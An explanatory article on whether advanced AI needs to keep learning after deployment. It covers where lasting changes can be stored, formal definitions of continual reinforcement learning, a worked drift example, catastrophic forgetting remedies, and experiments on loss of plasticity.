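# Continual learning and embodied agents: does advanced AI need to keep learning after deployment?

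## What continual learning and embodied agents are

Continual learning is lasting change in a system, during use, that makes it better at later tasks. People and animals learn this way all their lives. Most AI models do little of it, because developers leave a model's inner workings unchanged between its release and the next version. An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a body, which may be physical, such as a robot's, or simulated in a game or physics program. Researchers disagree about whether the most capable AI systems, with or without bodies, will have to keep learning after release, and about whether that ability could come out of ordinary training without anyone designing it.

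After six months at a shipping firm, an employee knows which customs form the port office always sends back, which customer wants a phone call, and what broke the last time someone changed the billing code. Hardly any of this is written down. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) may contain far more shipping law than the employee ever will, but it is the same model at the start of its hundredth session with the firm as it was at the start of its first. As Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), nothing from one conversation carries over to the next unless the system wrote notes, so without notes somebody has to explain the customs form again.

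### Training, release and use

A language model is a neural network made up of a very large number of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode patterns that help predict the next token. Developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a reward, to make it more useful and better behaved.

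Then they freeze the weights and release the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, a 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that it did a good job. The praise does not change the chatbot's weights.

The context, which is the model's current input, does change during use. It includes the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents that the software has added. The model computes one token from the context and the weights, the software appends that token to the context, and the cycle repeats. In-context learning is improvement that comes from material in the context, with no change to the weights. An external memory is a store outside the model, such as a file of notes or a database. It affects the model's output only when software copies part of it into the context. Transformer compares this arrangement to the film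 *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

### Where a lasting change can go

The easiest way to give a model new information is to put it in the context, where the model can use it at once. The information is lost when the session ends, and the space is small. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The huge potential implications of long context inference* that, if screenshots are used to record computer work, 1 million tokens hold at most half an hour, 10 million about six hours, and 10 billion eight months of continuous work. At that rate, the thousand or so hours an employee works in six months would take about 1.7 billion tokens. Transformer reported that several companies offered contexts of one or two million tokens in early 2026. Six months of work would need far fewer tokens if text and audio captured it well enough, which Epoch AI considers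 possible. Current language models also become less capable in long contexts, according to *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues.

An external memory outlasts the session. Writing to it takes almost no computation, a person can read and correct it, and one store can serve a single user or everybody. It can hold procedures as well as facts. Using the memory is harder, because software has to find the right record among many, and the record has to fit in the context with everything else the agent needs. If the search misses a note about a customs form, the agent can't use it.

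A change in the weights doesn't have to be looked up, takes no room in the context, and lasts until further training alters it. It is also the more expensive and riskier option. A person or program has to choose which experiences to train on, and new training can destroy old skills (catastrophic forgetting) or slowly reduce a network's ability to learn anything more (loss of plasticity). Keeping different weights for every user adds to the cost. A popular way to save money is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. These added weights take about as much storage as a short phone video, but Transformer reports that the method works poorly for large changes of skill.

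The same article describes developers retraining a model on all the old and new data whenever they update it, which overstates how much retraining is needed. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs less, which is to mix a small sample of the old text into the new. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned the new text this way with almost no loss in performance on the old.

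According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, current systems have no pathway for moving a lesson from the context to the weights. Researchers have built such pathways in the laboratory. In context distillation, for instance, they train a model to make the same predictions without a certain text in its context as it made with the text there. Lampinen thinks that a combination of notes, retrieval and distillation might be enough, and that the expense of frequent weight updates often holds it back.

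### Three definitions

Under the broadest definition in use, a continual learner is any agent that undergoes lasting updates during deployment, the period when a trained system does real work for users. The updates may change the agent's weights, context, memory or tools, or the program that runs the model. Whether a system meets this definition is close to a yes-or-no question, but continual learners vary in how well they learn, for instance in how much they gain from each experience and whether they keep their old skills. "Lasting" is loosely defined, so a single session that ran for months could qualify, even if everything in it was lost at the end.

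Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where change occurs. They write a system's internal state after turn *t* of session *s* as *z*(*s*,*t*), and treat its response to an input *x* as a draw from the probability distribution *p*(· | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*). In a frozen system the state stays at its starting value, so the same question yields the same distribution of answers for any user on any day. A continual learner's state can change within a session only (in-context learning), through a store that persists across sessions, or through the system's own parameters, chiefly its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues also distinguish the model from the system, which includes the model plus its interface and configuration. The two are often confused, but a frozen model can be part of a system that learns.

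They are mainly interested in continuous, automatic adaptation, so they exclude new versions from the developer and one-off retraining by a user. This boundary is clear enough for a yearly release, but it would be much less clear if a developer retrained a model on its users' sessions every few hours.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a stricter definition, reserving "real" continual learning for systems that build new knowledge and do not merely keep track of information. The main examples are a network that starts from random weights and becomes good at Atari games, the human brain, and the program AlphaZero, which improved by playing against itself. Each can develop new ways of making sense of its world, build on what it has already learned, and discover things that nobody showed it. Byrnes holds that a language model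 with frozen weights cannot do this in any serious way, but other researchers disagree.

One of Byrnes's readers gave the example of an agent that records a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up whenever the user asks. The agent is a continual learner under the broad definition, and Pacchiardi and colleagues would class it as storage-based. Byrnes replied that this is definitely not "real" continual learning, and had no opinion on whether to call it continual learning at all. The reader found this arbitrary, arguing that a system that can acquire new knowledge by any means is still learning. A harder case is an agent that fails to fix a bug several times, writes down the procedure that finally worked, and later uses it on new kinds of bugs. It is hard to say whether that note holds information or knowledge, and much of the disagreement about current systems concerns cases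 like this.

### Two research programmes

Research on continual learning in neural networks grew out of the finding that a network trained on something new can abruptly forget what it learned before, whereas people forget gradually. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit, and then on the 17 that add two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within five rounds of training on the new sums, the network's correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%, and by the fifteenth round it got none right.

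Other researchers aimed to do more than prevent forgetting. *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (Ring, 1994) defined continual learning as "the constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind". Ring's agent, CHILD, built new skills from existing ones, which helped it learn harder tasks faster. In the same year, *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Thrun, 1994) applied the idea to a robot that faces many tasks over its lifetime. The robot reused neural network models of its own actions from related tasks, and learned to drive to a marked object in an ordinary office in under ten minutes. Thrun and Mitchell (1995) argued in *Lifelong Robot Learning* that robots could not learn control in complex settings in a reasonable time without transfer, in which learning one task helps with learning another.

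The field called continual learning then took a narrower approach. Hou and colleagues find that most of its classical methods assume that learning happens in a dedicated stage before deployment, that what the system learns is stored in its weights, and that it learns through small changes to those weights that reduce error on collected data. A typical experiment trains a network on one task after another, without access to the earlier data, and measures its error over all the tasks so far. A good score shows that a network can learn tasks in sequence, but not whether a deployed system needs to.

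In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) returned to the larger aim of building long-lived agents that interact with a world vastly more complex than themselves and learn to predict and control what they sense, above all a reward signal. Their most distinctive commitment is "temporal uniformity", which means the agent runs the same algorithms at every moment, with no special training period, so if it learns at all, it learns on every step. They describe this as partly a self-imposed discipline and accept that exceptions may be wise.

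The plan has twelve steps, which run from simple learning units through planning to complete prototype agents, and finally to agents that amplify a person's abilities. The first step shows the flavour. A single unit predicts a target that drifts over time, and after each example it adjusts every weight by the rule

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + *α*ᵢ (*y*\* − *y*) *x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is one input after rescaling, *y* is the unit's output, *y*\* is the correct output, and *α*ᵢ is the step size, which sets how far the weight moves. In conventional methods, an engineer often chooses one step size for all the weights. The Alberta Plan uses another algorithm to learn a separate step size for each weight, which is a simple form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Freezing a model at release corresponds to setting every *α*ᵢ to zero.

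None of this is evidence that advanced AI must keep learning. Sutton and colleagues take it as a premise that agents must continually learn to adapt to a complex, changing world. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that some standard foundations of reinforcement learning, including its focus on finding one optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions), work against continual learning.

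Embodied agents have a partly separate history. Robots let researchers study learning in a real body, but they gather experience slowly, their parts wear out, and someone often has to reset the scene after each attempt. Simulation eases these problems because a computer can run many copies of a scene at once and reset them automatically, though simulated scenes differ somewhat from real ones. In both settings, reinforcement learning lets an agent gather its own data by acting, whereas older methods relied on hand-written rules or a fixed set of examples.

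*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects continual learning with embodiment. It argues that an agent must keep interacting with the world and refining its understanding, because no finite description can fully capture the world. The paper draws on Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024), which holds that the world is so much larger than the agent that it will always appear to be changing. But an agent can interact with the world without learning from it. A robot arm with frozen weights can use sensor feedback to correct its grip from moment to moment and be no better at gripping a month later. Learning doesn't require a body either, since a chatbot with a good external memory can improve from week to week.

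### What the main question contains

"Does advanced AI need to keep learning after deployment?" combines at least four questions, and evidence about one may not help answer the others.

Whether an AI needs continual learning depends on the task. Lampinen thinks continual learning is very important but concedes that it is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal. A mathematician may pick up a new area more efficiently than a language model does, but the model may still produce new insights there. Mathematics is mostly public, however, and its theorems stay true, while the port office's habits are private and may change next month. Shibhansh Dohare, a researcher on continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that a robot could come across vastly more than a model that works only with text, so findings about robots may not carry over to coding assistants, or the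 reverse. The answer also depends on whether "need" means that a frozen system cannot do the job, or only that it does the job worse or at greater cost. In the second case, periodic retraining, in which the developer replaces the model at intervals with one that has had further training, might close the gap.

The length of time matters just as much. Byrnes allows that future language models might reproduce what a sealed-off group of geniuses could do in a minute, but denies that longer contexts alone would let them match what the group could do in a hundred years. Most paid work falls between these extremes. A frozen model that handles a day's task without help has shown real ability, but it hasn't shown that it could match the employee at the shipping firm after six months.

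Even people who agree that some learning after deployment is necessary may disagree about where the changes must be stored. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explores whether written memory could replace weight updates. It proposes training a model to write notes for itself, scoring the notes by how well the model then performs on both similar and dissimilar tasks, and penalising length so that the notes fit in the context. Its author had not tried the experiment. If this worked, AI might well need continual learning without ever needing to update its weights after deployment.

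Finally, developers may have to design the ability to keep learning, or it may emerge from training. In-context learning is the standard example of emergence, because developers trained models to predict text and found that the models could pick up new tasks from their input. Byrnes expects "real" continual learning to come from a learning algorithm that somebody writes on purpose. Mixed cases are likely. Engineers might build the memory store while training teaches the model what to put in it, and the Alberta Plan's system learns its step sizes using a rule that people wrote. A laboratory network that learned how to learn, with no such rule in its code, would show that the ability can emerge unplanned, but not that every AI system needs it, since a warehouse robot might still do well without it.

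## Theory of when the best agent never stops learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. Whether a problem is continual therefore depends on the task, not on the algorithm used. Running an algorithm that learns forever does not make checkers a continual problem, and freezing a trading program does not stop the stock market from changing. The hard part is defining what it means for an arbitrary agent to stop learning.

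### Histories, policy sets and learning rules

Formally, an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and this repeats forever. The history *h* is the full list of actions and observations so far. An agent is a function *λ* that gives, for every possible history, the probability of each action it might take next. This definition covers learners as well as fixed programs, because a learner's next action also depends only on its past and on chance. But it makes learning hard to see, because a single fixed function describes a learner's whole lifetime, including every change it will ever make.

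To bring learning back into view, Abel and colleagues pick out a set of simpler agents, which they call a basis and which amounts to a policy set. For a neural network, the natural policy set has one member for each possible setting of the weights. A learning rule *σ* assigns a member of the set to each history, and the agent then acts as that member would:

*λ*(*h*) = *σ*(*h*)(*h*)

Ordinary training is a learning rule in this sense, since it changes a network's weights in response to data. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates the idea, an agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one member of the policy set for good. A continual learning agent never does. Under the strict version, even one possible history in which the agent settled down would disqualify it. A problem is continual if every best-performing agent is a continual learning agent. It follows that no single member of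 the policy set is among the best agents for such a problem.

In checkers, the best agent can stop learning. Schaeffer and colleagues solved the game in 2007, and Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, point out that more learning would not improve the win rate of Schaeffer's program. The computer can hold a perfect policy, so it can stop searching for a better one. But this depends on how performance is measured. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a program that studied one careless opponent might beat that opponent more often than a program that only ensures it never loses.

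Abel and colleagues use a small grid world as an example of a problem that does count as continual. It has ten versions with different layouts of walls and rewards. At each step the version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching, and the agent sees only which square it is on. The policy set contains rules that choose an action from the current square alone, with some random moves mixed in. Each version has its own best rule, so an agent that settles on one of them will have the wrong rule after the next switch. In simulation, a learner with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward, averaged over 250 runs, than one whose step size shrank to zero, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

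Suppose the policy set also includes a rule that uses the recent past to work out which of the ten versions is running, and then plays the right strategy for it. An agent could adopt this rule at the start and never switch again. If the rule identifies the version as well as anything could, that agent is among the best, so the problem no longer counts as continual, even though the grid world has not changed. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, there is always another policy set that generates the same agents and makes the problem non-continual.

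They deny that this makes the definition empty. They conjecture that any account of learning and convergence needs some arbitrary reference point, and they say that in practice the hardware and the network design narrow the choice. That answer is reasonable for an engineer with one network, who can take its possible weight settings as the policy set. It helps less when people disagree about whether a system that reads its own notes is learning, because the two sides are using different policy sets. The definition also ranks agents without measuring the gap between them, so the best agent for some job may never stop learning and yet do only a little better than the best frozen one.

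### Tracking in a world that stays the same

Endless learning can help even when the world doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) gives examples in which tracking, where a learner keeps adjusting to recent experience, outperforms convergence, where it settles on the best single answer.

Their simplest case is the Black and White problem, which Juneja (2020) describes in a student summary of the paper. An agent wanders at random over squares whose colours never change, with the black squares in one block and the white in another. From time to time it has to predict the colour of the square it is about to look at, using only one adjustable number. Since half the squares are black, the best permanent setting is a 50% chance of black, which is no better than guessing. A tracker adjusts the number sharply after each look. If it has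 just seen black, it is probably still among black squares, so it predicts black and is usually right.

Sutton, Koop and Silver found the same advantage in computer Go. According to Juneja, they showed positions on a 5×5 board where the tracking agent found the correct move and the converging agent missed it, although both represented the board in the same way.

These examples prove that tracking can beat every converging algorithm in an unchanging world, but not that it usually does. The Black and White result depends on what the agent sees changing little from one moment to the next, and it would vanish if each look landed on a random square. It also depends on the agent being very small. An agent with room for a map of the squares and a record of its position could learn the layout once and then stop learning.

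### Limited capacity

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory around that second condition. It defines the aim of continual learning as maximizing average reward over an unlimited future with limited computation. Under this aim, forgetting information is harmless if it will never be useful again, and an agent that forgets something useful can still do well if it relearns it quickly.

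Kumar and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts electricity prices. Suppose there are two seasons, each with its own fixed price pattern. A network with room for both patterns can learn them and then stop learning. A smaller network, with room for only one, does best by relearning each season's pattern when that season arrives. They compare the smaller network to a person who has to work out the same tax forms again every year.

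Another example shows that too little memory can permanently limit an agent's accuracy. The agent predicts a string of bits, in which each bit differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability *p*. An agent with plenty of memory can estimate *p* more and more accurately. An agent with one bit of memory has no room for an estimate, so in the paper's solution it stores the latest bit and relies on its designer's prior beliefs about *p*. If every value of *p* was equally likely at the start, an agent that knew *p* would predict correctly 75% of the time on average, while the one-bit agent would be right 50% of the time, however long it ran.

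The examples rest on a theorem about prediction. An agent can improve on an uninformed guess by at most the amount of useful information in its stored state, which cannot exceed the total information it stores. Kumar and colleagues also split the error of an agent with limited memory into two parts. One part comes from useful information the agent had and lost, and the other from useful information it saw but failed to take in. When memory is full, reducing one part tends to increase the other.

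Behdin and colleagues read too much into this work when they cite it as showing that agents with limited resources need continual learning to sustain their performance. Every real agent has limited resources, including the network that learned both price patterns and then had nothing more to learn. The need to keep learning depends on whether an agent's capacity falls short of what the task demands. The theory also assumes an unlimited future, so, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can waste its first 10,000 steps and still get the same long-run average as one that didn't. If a developer is going to replace a model in six months, its users may care mostly about what happens in the first 10,000 steps.

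### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis supplies the missing premise, that no agent has the capacity to store the full solution. If it is right, every agent should keep revising an approximate solution to suit its present circumstances. A larger model would do better but would still need to keep learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns the hypothesis into two requirements for test environments, that extra capacity never brings diminishing returns and that the best agent of any finite size never stops learning. Researchers can build such an environment, but whether freight forwarding or radiology resembles it is an empirical question.

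In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to derive the limit on an agent's capacity from its place in the world. They treat the environment as a computer that can run any algorithm, with the same local rules everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite patch of this environment. They prove that, because the patch can hold only a limited amount of information, there are always patterns of input and output that the agent cannot produce, however large it is.

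This holds for any agent in such an environment, but it doesn't show that any useful job requires one of those patterns. A checkers program also runs in a big world, but its task is small enough to fit within the program's capacity.

Their second result goes further and needs a stronger assumption. An agent is suboptimal if it stops learning, they prove, provided that its goal is to maximise a quantity they call interactivity:

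interactivity = *K*(future) − *K*(future | past)

*K* is the length of the shortest program that would output the agent's future inputs and actions, measured first without the agent's past and then with it. The score is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from what came before. Nobody can compute *K* in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead, subtracting the error of a predictor that keeps learning from the error of one frozen now. If the agent's predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero, so the result is nearly true by definition. It would apply to a warehouse robot only if interactivity were a good proxy for what the warehouse's operators want, and the researchers call their thesis about what interactivity measures speculative.

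An incentive to keep learning doesn't guarantee the ability to do so. Among networks trained to seek interactivity, purely linear ones sustained it, while those with a standard nonlinear unit collapsed.

### How much a frozen copy loses

None of these results says how much an agent loses by stopping. A small calculation does, for one simple case. A target *θ* starts somewhere on a line, and at each step it moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance 0.01. The learner then receives an observation *y*, which is the target's position plus noise of variance 1. It moves its estimate *m* a tenth of the way towards what it observed:

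*m* ← *m* + 0.1 (*y* − *m*)

Let *P* be the mean squared error just after an update. The target's next move raises the error to *P* + 0.01. The update then keeps nine tenths of the gap between estimate and target, and adds one tenth of the observation noise. These two parts are independent, so their variances add, with each fraction squared:

new *P* = 0.9² × (*P* + 0.01) + 0.1² × 1

The error stops changing when the new *P* equals the old one. Then 0.19 *P* = 0.0181, so *P* is about 0.095. The error stays near this level instead of shrinking to zero or growing without limit.

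If we freeze a copy of the estimate, each independent step of the target adds 0.01 to the copy's expected squared error, so the error after *k* steps is 0.095 + 0.01*k*. After 1,000 steps it is about 10.1, more than a hundred times the error of the learner that keeps updating.

A developer could also refresh the frozen copy from the running learner every *N* steps. The copy's age then cycles from 0 to *N* − 1, with an average of (*N* − 1)/2, so

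average error = 0.095 + 0.01 × (*N* − 1)/2

Refreshing every 100 steps gives about 0.59, and refreshing every 10 steps gives about 0.14. Many users might never notice the difference between 0.14 and 0.095.

How much error freezing adds depends on how far the target drifts between updates. If the drift variance were a hundred times smaller, refreshing every 1,000 steps would add only 0.05 to the error. With no drift, a frozen copy would never get worse, and learning at a constant rate would be a mistake, because the running learner would keep reacting to noise and its error would stay near 0.053. A plain average of 1,000 observations would bring the error down to 0.001. That average keeps getting closer to the target but never quite stops changing, so under the strict definition it never stops learning. Abel and colleagues mention a looser definition that would count it as settled, since it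 only requires an agent to stay close enough to a fixed policy.

With the drift restored, the plain average lags further and further behind the target because it gives old observations the same weight as new ones. After 1,000 steps, its error is about 3.3. Kumar and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which the target tends to return to zero, and find that the best step size shrinks as the target slows down. In the example here, the best constant step size is about 0.095, so 0.1 is nearly ideal.

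Two assumptions in the calculation make periodic refreshing look better than it is. The first is that somebody runs the live learner and feeds it the same observations. If the port office's replies never leave the shipping firm, the developer has nothing to refresh from. The second is that each new copy starts fully up to date. Kumar and colleagues describe a common practice in which a developer trains a new model from scratch every month on the past twelve months of data. If old and new data count equally, that model is partly out of date on its first day.

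### The argument for deployed systems

Behdin and colleagues apply the theory to reinforcement learning systems in real use. Most follow a pattern they call "train-then-fix". AlphaGo, for example, had a fixed policy when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They accept that this worked, since such games are stable or the deployment is short. For longer deployments, they identify four sources of change.

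An agent's own actions can change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters the tastes of the people it serves. Surroundings also change on their own as seasons turn, markets shift and machines wear out. Goals change when regulators or managers revise what they want. Finally, agents meet situations that training didn't cover, which Behdin and colleagues regard as inevitable in a big world. In their demonstration, a pendulum's joint gradually rusts. A policy trained beforehand fails as friction builds up, while a learner that keeps updating maintains its performance. They also cite the code-completion tool Cursor, Lyft's matching of drivers to riders, and robots trained in simulation and then used in the real world.

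These are four reasons to expect the target to drift, but they don't show how much. Goals are a special case because the people who change a goal usually know they have done so. If a manager puts a new refund policy in a language model's instructions, the model may need no trial and error to follow it.

Behdin and colleagues limit their case for learning after deployment to "measurable deployment", where the agent cannot reach an optimal policy with its available capacity and resources but still receives a reward signal that its designers can trust. They argue that a frozen agent in those conditions discards information that would improve it.

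One objection is that developers already retrain their systems, and that retraining is itself a learning rule. Behdin and colleagues concede this, but they point out that people usually decide when and how to retrain, so the system improves only as fast as people notice problems. That is a handicap for a probe on another planet, where nobody knows in advance what it will meet. It matters much less where developers can see performance slipping on a dashboard and a new model is cheap. In the drift example, the error depends on the interval between updates, not on whether a person or a program set it. Behdin and colleagues are more cautious in their advice to practitioners than in their title. They recommend asking whether feedback continues after release, whether performance gets worse without intervention, and whether retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three hold, they say,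 a fixed policy sacrifices performance. Where retraining is affordable, fast and sufficient, developers could reasonably keep relying on it.

A frozen language model can also learn in context. If it kept the estimate *m* in its context and applied the same update after every observation, it would track the target exactly as well as a system that stored *m* as a weight. This model has settled on one policy and stopped learning if the policy set consists of weight settings, but it never settles if the set consists of the different ways the model behaves with different contexts. The definition allows either choice, so it can't show that lasting change has to be in the weights.

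Capacity is the better test, because a context can easily hold one drifting number, but a job may involve thousands of changing facts and skills that took months to build. Behdin and colleagues accept that in-context learning could in principle count as a continual learning rule, but they leave open whether a finite context is enough for exploration and for credit assignment (working out which earlier action led to a reward).

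The need for a trustworthy reward limits their argument more than either objection does. In their example, engineers can score everything a Roomba robot vacuum does in a factory, but in a home it gets only occasional feedback. Their claim that there is nothing to learn from without a reward is too strong, because the learner in the drift example receives no reward and improves by comparing its estimate with what it observes. Language models learn from text in a similar way. But to learn what to do, and not only to predict, an agent needs some indication of which outcomes are good.

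Learning from a faulty signal can be worse than not learning. Suppose a sensor fault makes every observation read 1 too high. The running learner adjusts to the faulty readings within a few dozen steps, and its error settles near 1.1 because it is now tracking a value 1 above the true one. A copy frozen just before the fault takes 100 steps to reach the same error.

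## Experiments on networks that keep changing their weights

Learning from an accurate signal can still cause catastrophic forgetting or loss of plasticity. Researchers usually study both in the laboratory, using a sequence of tasks to represent the stream of work a deployed system would encounter.

### Why new learning erases old learning

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many days a shipment will take to arrive. Its prediction is

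days = *w*₁ × abroad + *w*₂ × food

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Task A contains only food going abroad, which takes 2 days because it gets priority. Task B contains only other goods going abroad, which take 3 days. One setting is right for both tasks: *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1.

Both weights start at zero. In task A both inputs are 1, so training raises the two weights together until each equals 1 and the prediction is 2 days. In task B the food input is always 0, so training changes only *w*₁, which rises to 3. The network now predicts 4 days for food, which is 2 days off, the same error as before any training. Nothing in task B's data showed that *w*₂ had to fall to offset the rise in *w*₁.

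The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. Training on both kinds of goods at once leads to the weights 3 and −1, because no other weights fit both. But replay needs a supply of old examples, and Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the amount stored would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

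Language models can get around this because they can generate text like their training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and used the copy to generate practice examples of the earlier tasks, the forgetting disappeared. They also trained Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell, as long as the training penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself.

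Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted to do without old examples altogether. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, resists changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = *L*_B(*θ*) + Σᵢ (*λ*/2) *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*\*_A,ᵢ)²

*L*_B(*θ*) is the error on task B when the weights are *θ*. *θ*\*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight *i* at the end of task A, so the bracket measures how far the weight has moved since. *F*ᵢ estimates how sharply task A's error would rise if that weight moved. It is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which near a minimum matches the second derivative of the error. *λ* sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

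In the shipping example, this doesn't work very well. Both weights matter equally to task A, so both springs are equally stiff. If *λ* and both *F*ᵢ are 1, and the error on task B is half the squared difference, then *w*₁ stops at 2 and *w*₂ stays at 1. The network predicts 3 days for food and 2 for other goods, each a day off. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it cannot account for how a change in one could cancel a change in the other. It works better in large networks, because many settings of the weights solve the same task, and one that solves task B is often close to the solution for task A.

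Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on pictures of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. Networks trained the ordinary way forgot the earlier shufflings. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, a network learned many shufflings in a row with only a modest rise in error. The team also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scored so that human-level play on all ten would earn 10. Agents trained the ordinary way never scored above 1, because they could play only one game at a time. Agents trained with the new method could play several, but they also had a module for recognising the game, some weights reserved for each game, and short-term replay. In a replication on shuffled and rotated digits, Loke, Quadri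 and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method's penalty greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows learning.

Other methods lock some of the weights completely. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, describes two of them. Progressive networks freeze everything learned so far and add a new subnetwork for each task. PackNet prunes a network and uses masks to select different weights for different tasks. The shipping network would get a separate weight for goods other than food. Locking weights prevents forgetting, but it also keeps those weights from improving, and the network has to keep growing or run out of free weights.

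Most of these tests used classification tasks with clear boundaries between them. In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) doubt that the results carry over to other kinds of work. They give the example of a robot that pushes boxes whose hidden contents shift the centre of mass. The boxes vary continuously, so the robot never meets a distinct new "task", and forgetting a little about rare boxes may help it with common ones.

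### Loss of plasticity

A network could lose the ability to learn even if it never forgot anything. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in Nature, using a long series of tasks built from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the collection's 1,000 kinds gave about half a million possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 1,200 small images, going through the set 250 times, then tested it on 200 new ones and moved on to the next pair. The test covered only the current pair, so a falling score could not come from forgetting earlier ones.

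On the early tasks, networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, at every step size the researchers tried, accuracy had dropped to near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

A second experiment used a larger network with the standard techniques of the time, and added five new classes of image at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. At first this network beat one trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 classes it fell behind, and the gap grew until its accuracy was 5% lower with all 100 classes.

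The researchers also trained a simulated ant with eight joints to walk forwards, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Performance also collapsed when the friction stayed constant, after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. An agent's data changes as its behaviour changes, even on a constant floor. Most of the networks' units had gone dormant, and the weights had kept growing.

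Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting the units that do the least. For each unit it maintains a running score

*u* ← 0.99 *u* + 0.01 |*h*| Σ|*w*|

where *h* is the unit's current output and the sum covers the weights on its outgoing connections. A low score means that the unit has little effect on the next layer. From time to time, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it fresh random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the newcomer does not disturb what the network already does. A new unit therefore starts with a score of zero, and the algorithm has to protect it from being reset again until it has had time to prove useful. In the ImageNet experiment this period lasted 100 updates. Resets are rare. In the last layer of the network that learned 100 classes, which had 512 units, there was about one every 200 updates.

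Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept learning well on all these problems for as long as the experiments ran. The network controlling the ant also needed a small penalty on large weights. But the ImageNet test measured only how well the network learned new pairs, so it doesn't show whether the network could still tell cats from houses 2,000 tasks later.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs an added source of randomness to keep learning indefinitely. One of their own results makes this conclusion look too strong. Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step and adds no randomness, kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

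In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues also found a remedy without random resets. They traced plasticity loss to several independent mechanisms. No single fix worked everywhere, but weight decay combined with layer normalisation was highly effective. Layer normalisation rescales the signals in a layer to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse. The most likely explanation is that normalisation helps in combination with weight decay but is unreliable alone. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), a layer-normalised network lost plasticity on the ImageNet sequence in all ten runs, with a gap of 17.8 points. Adding a centring step removed nearly all of the loss.

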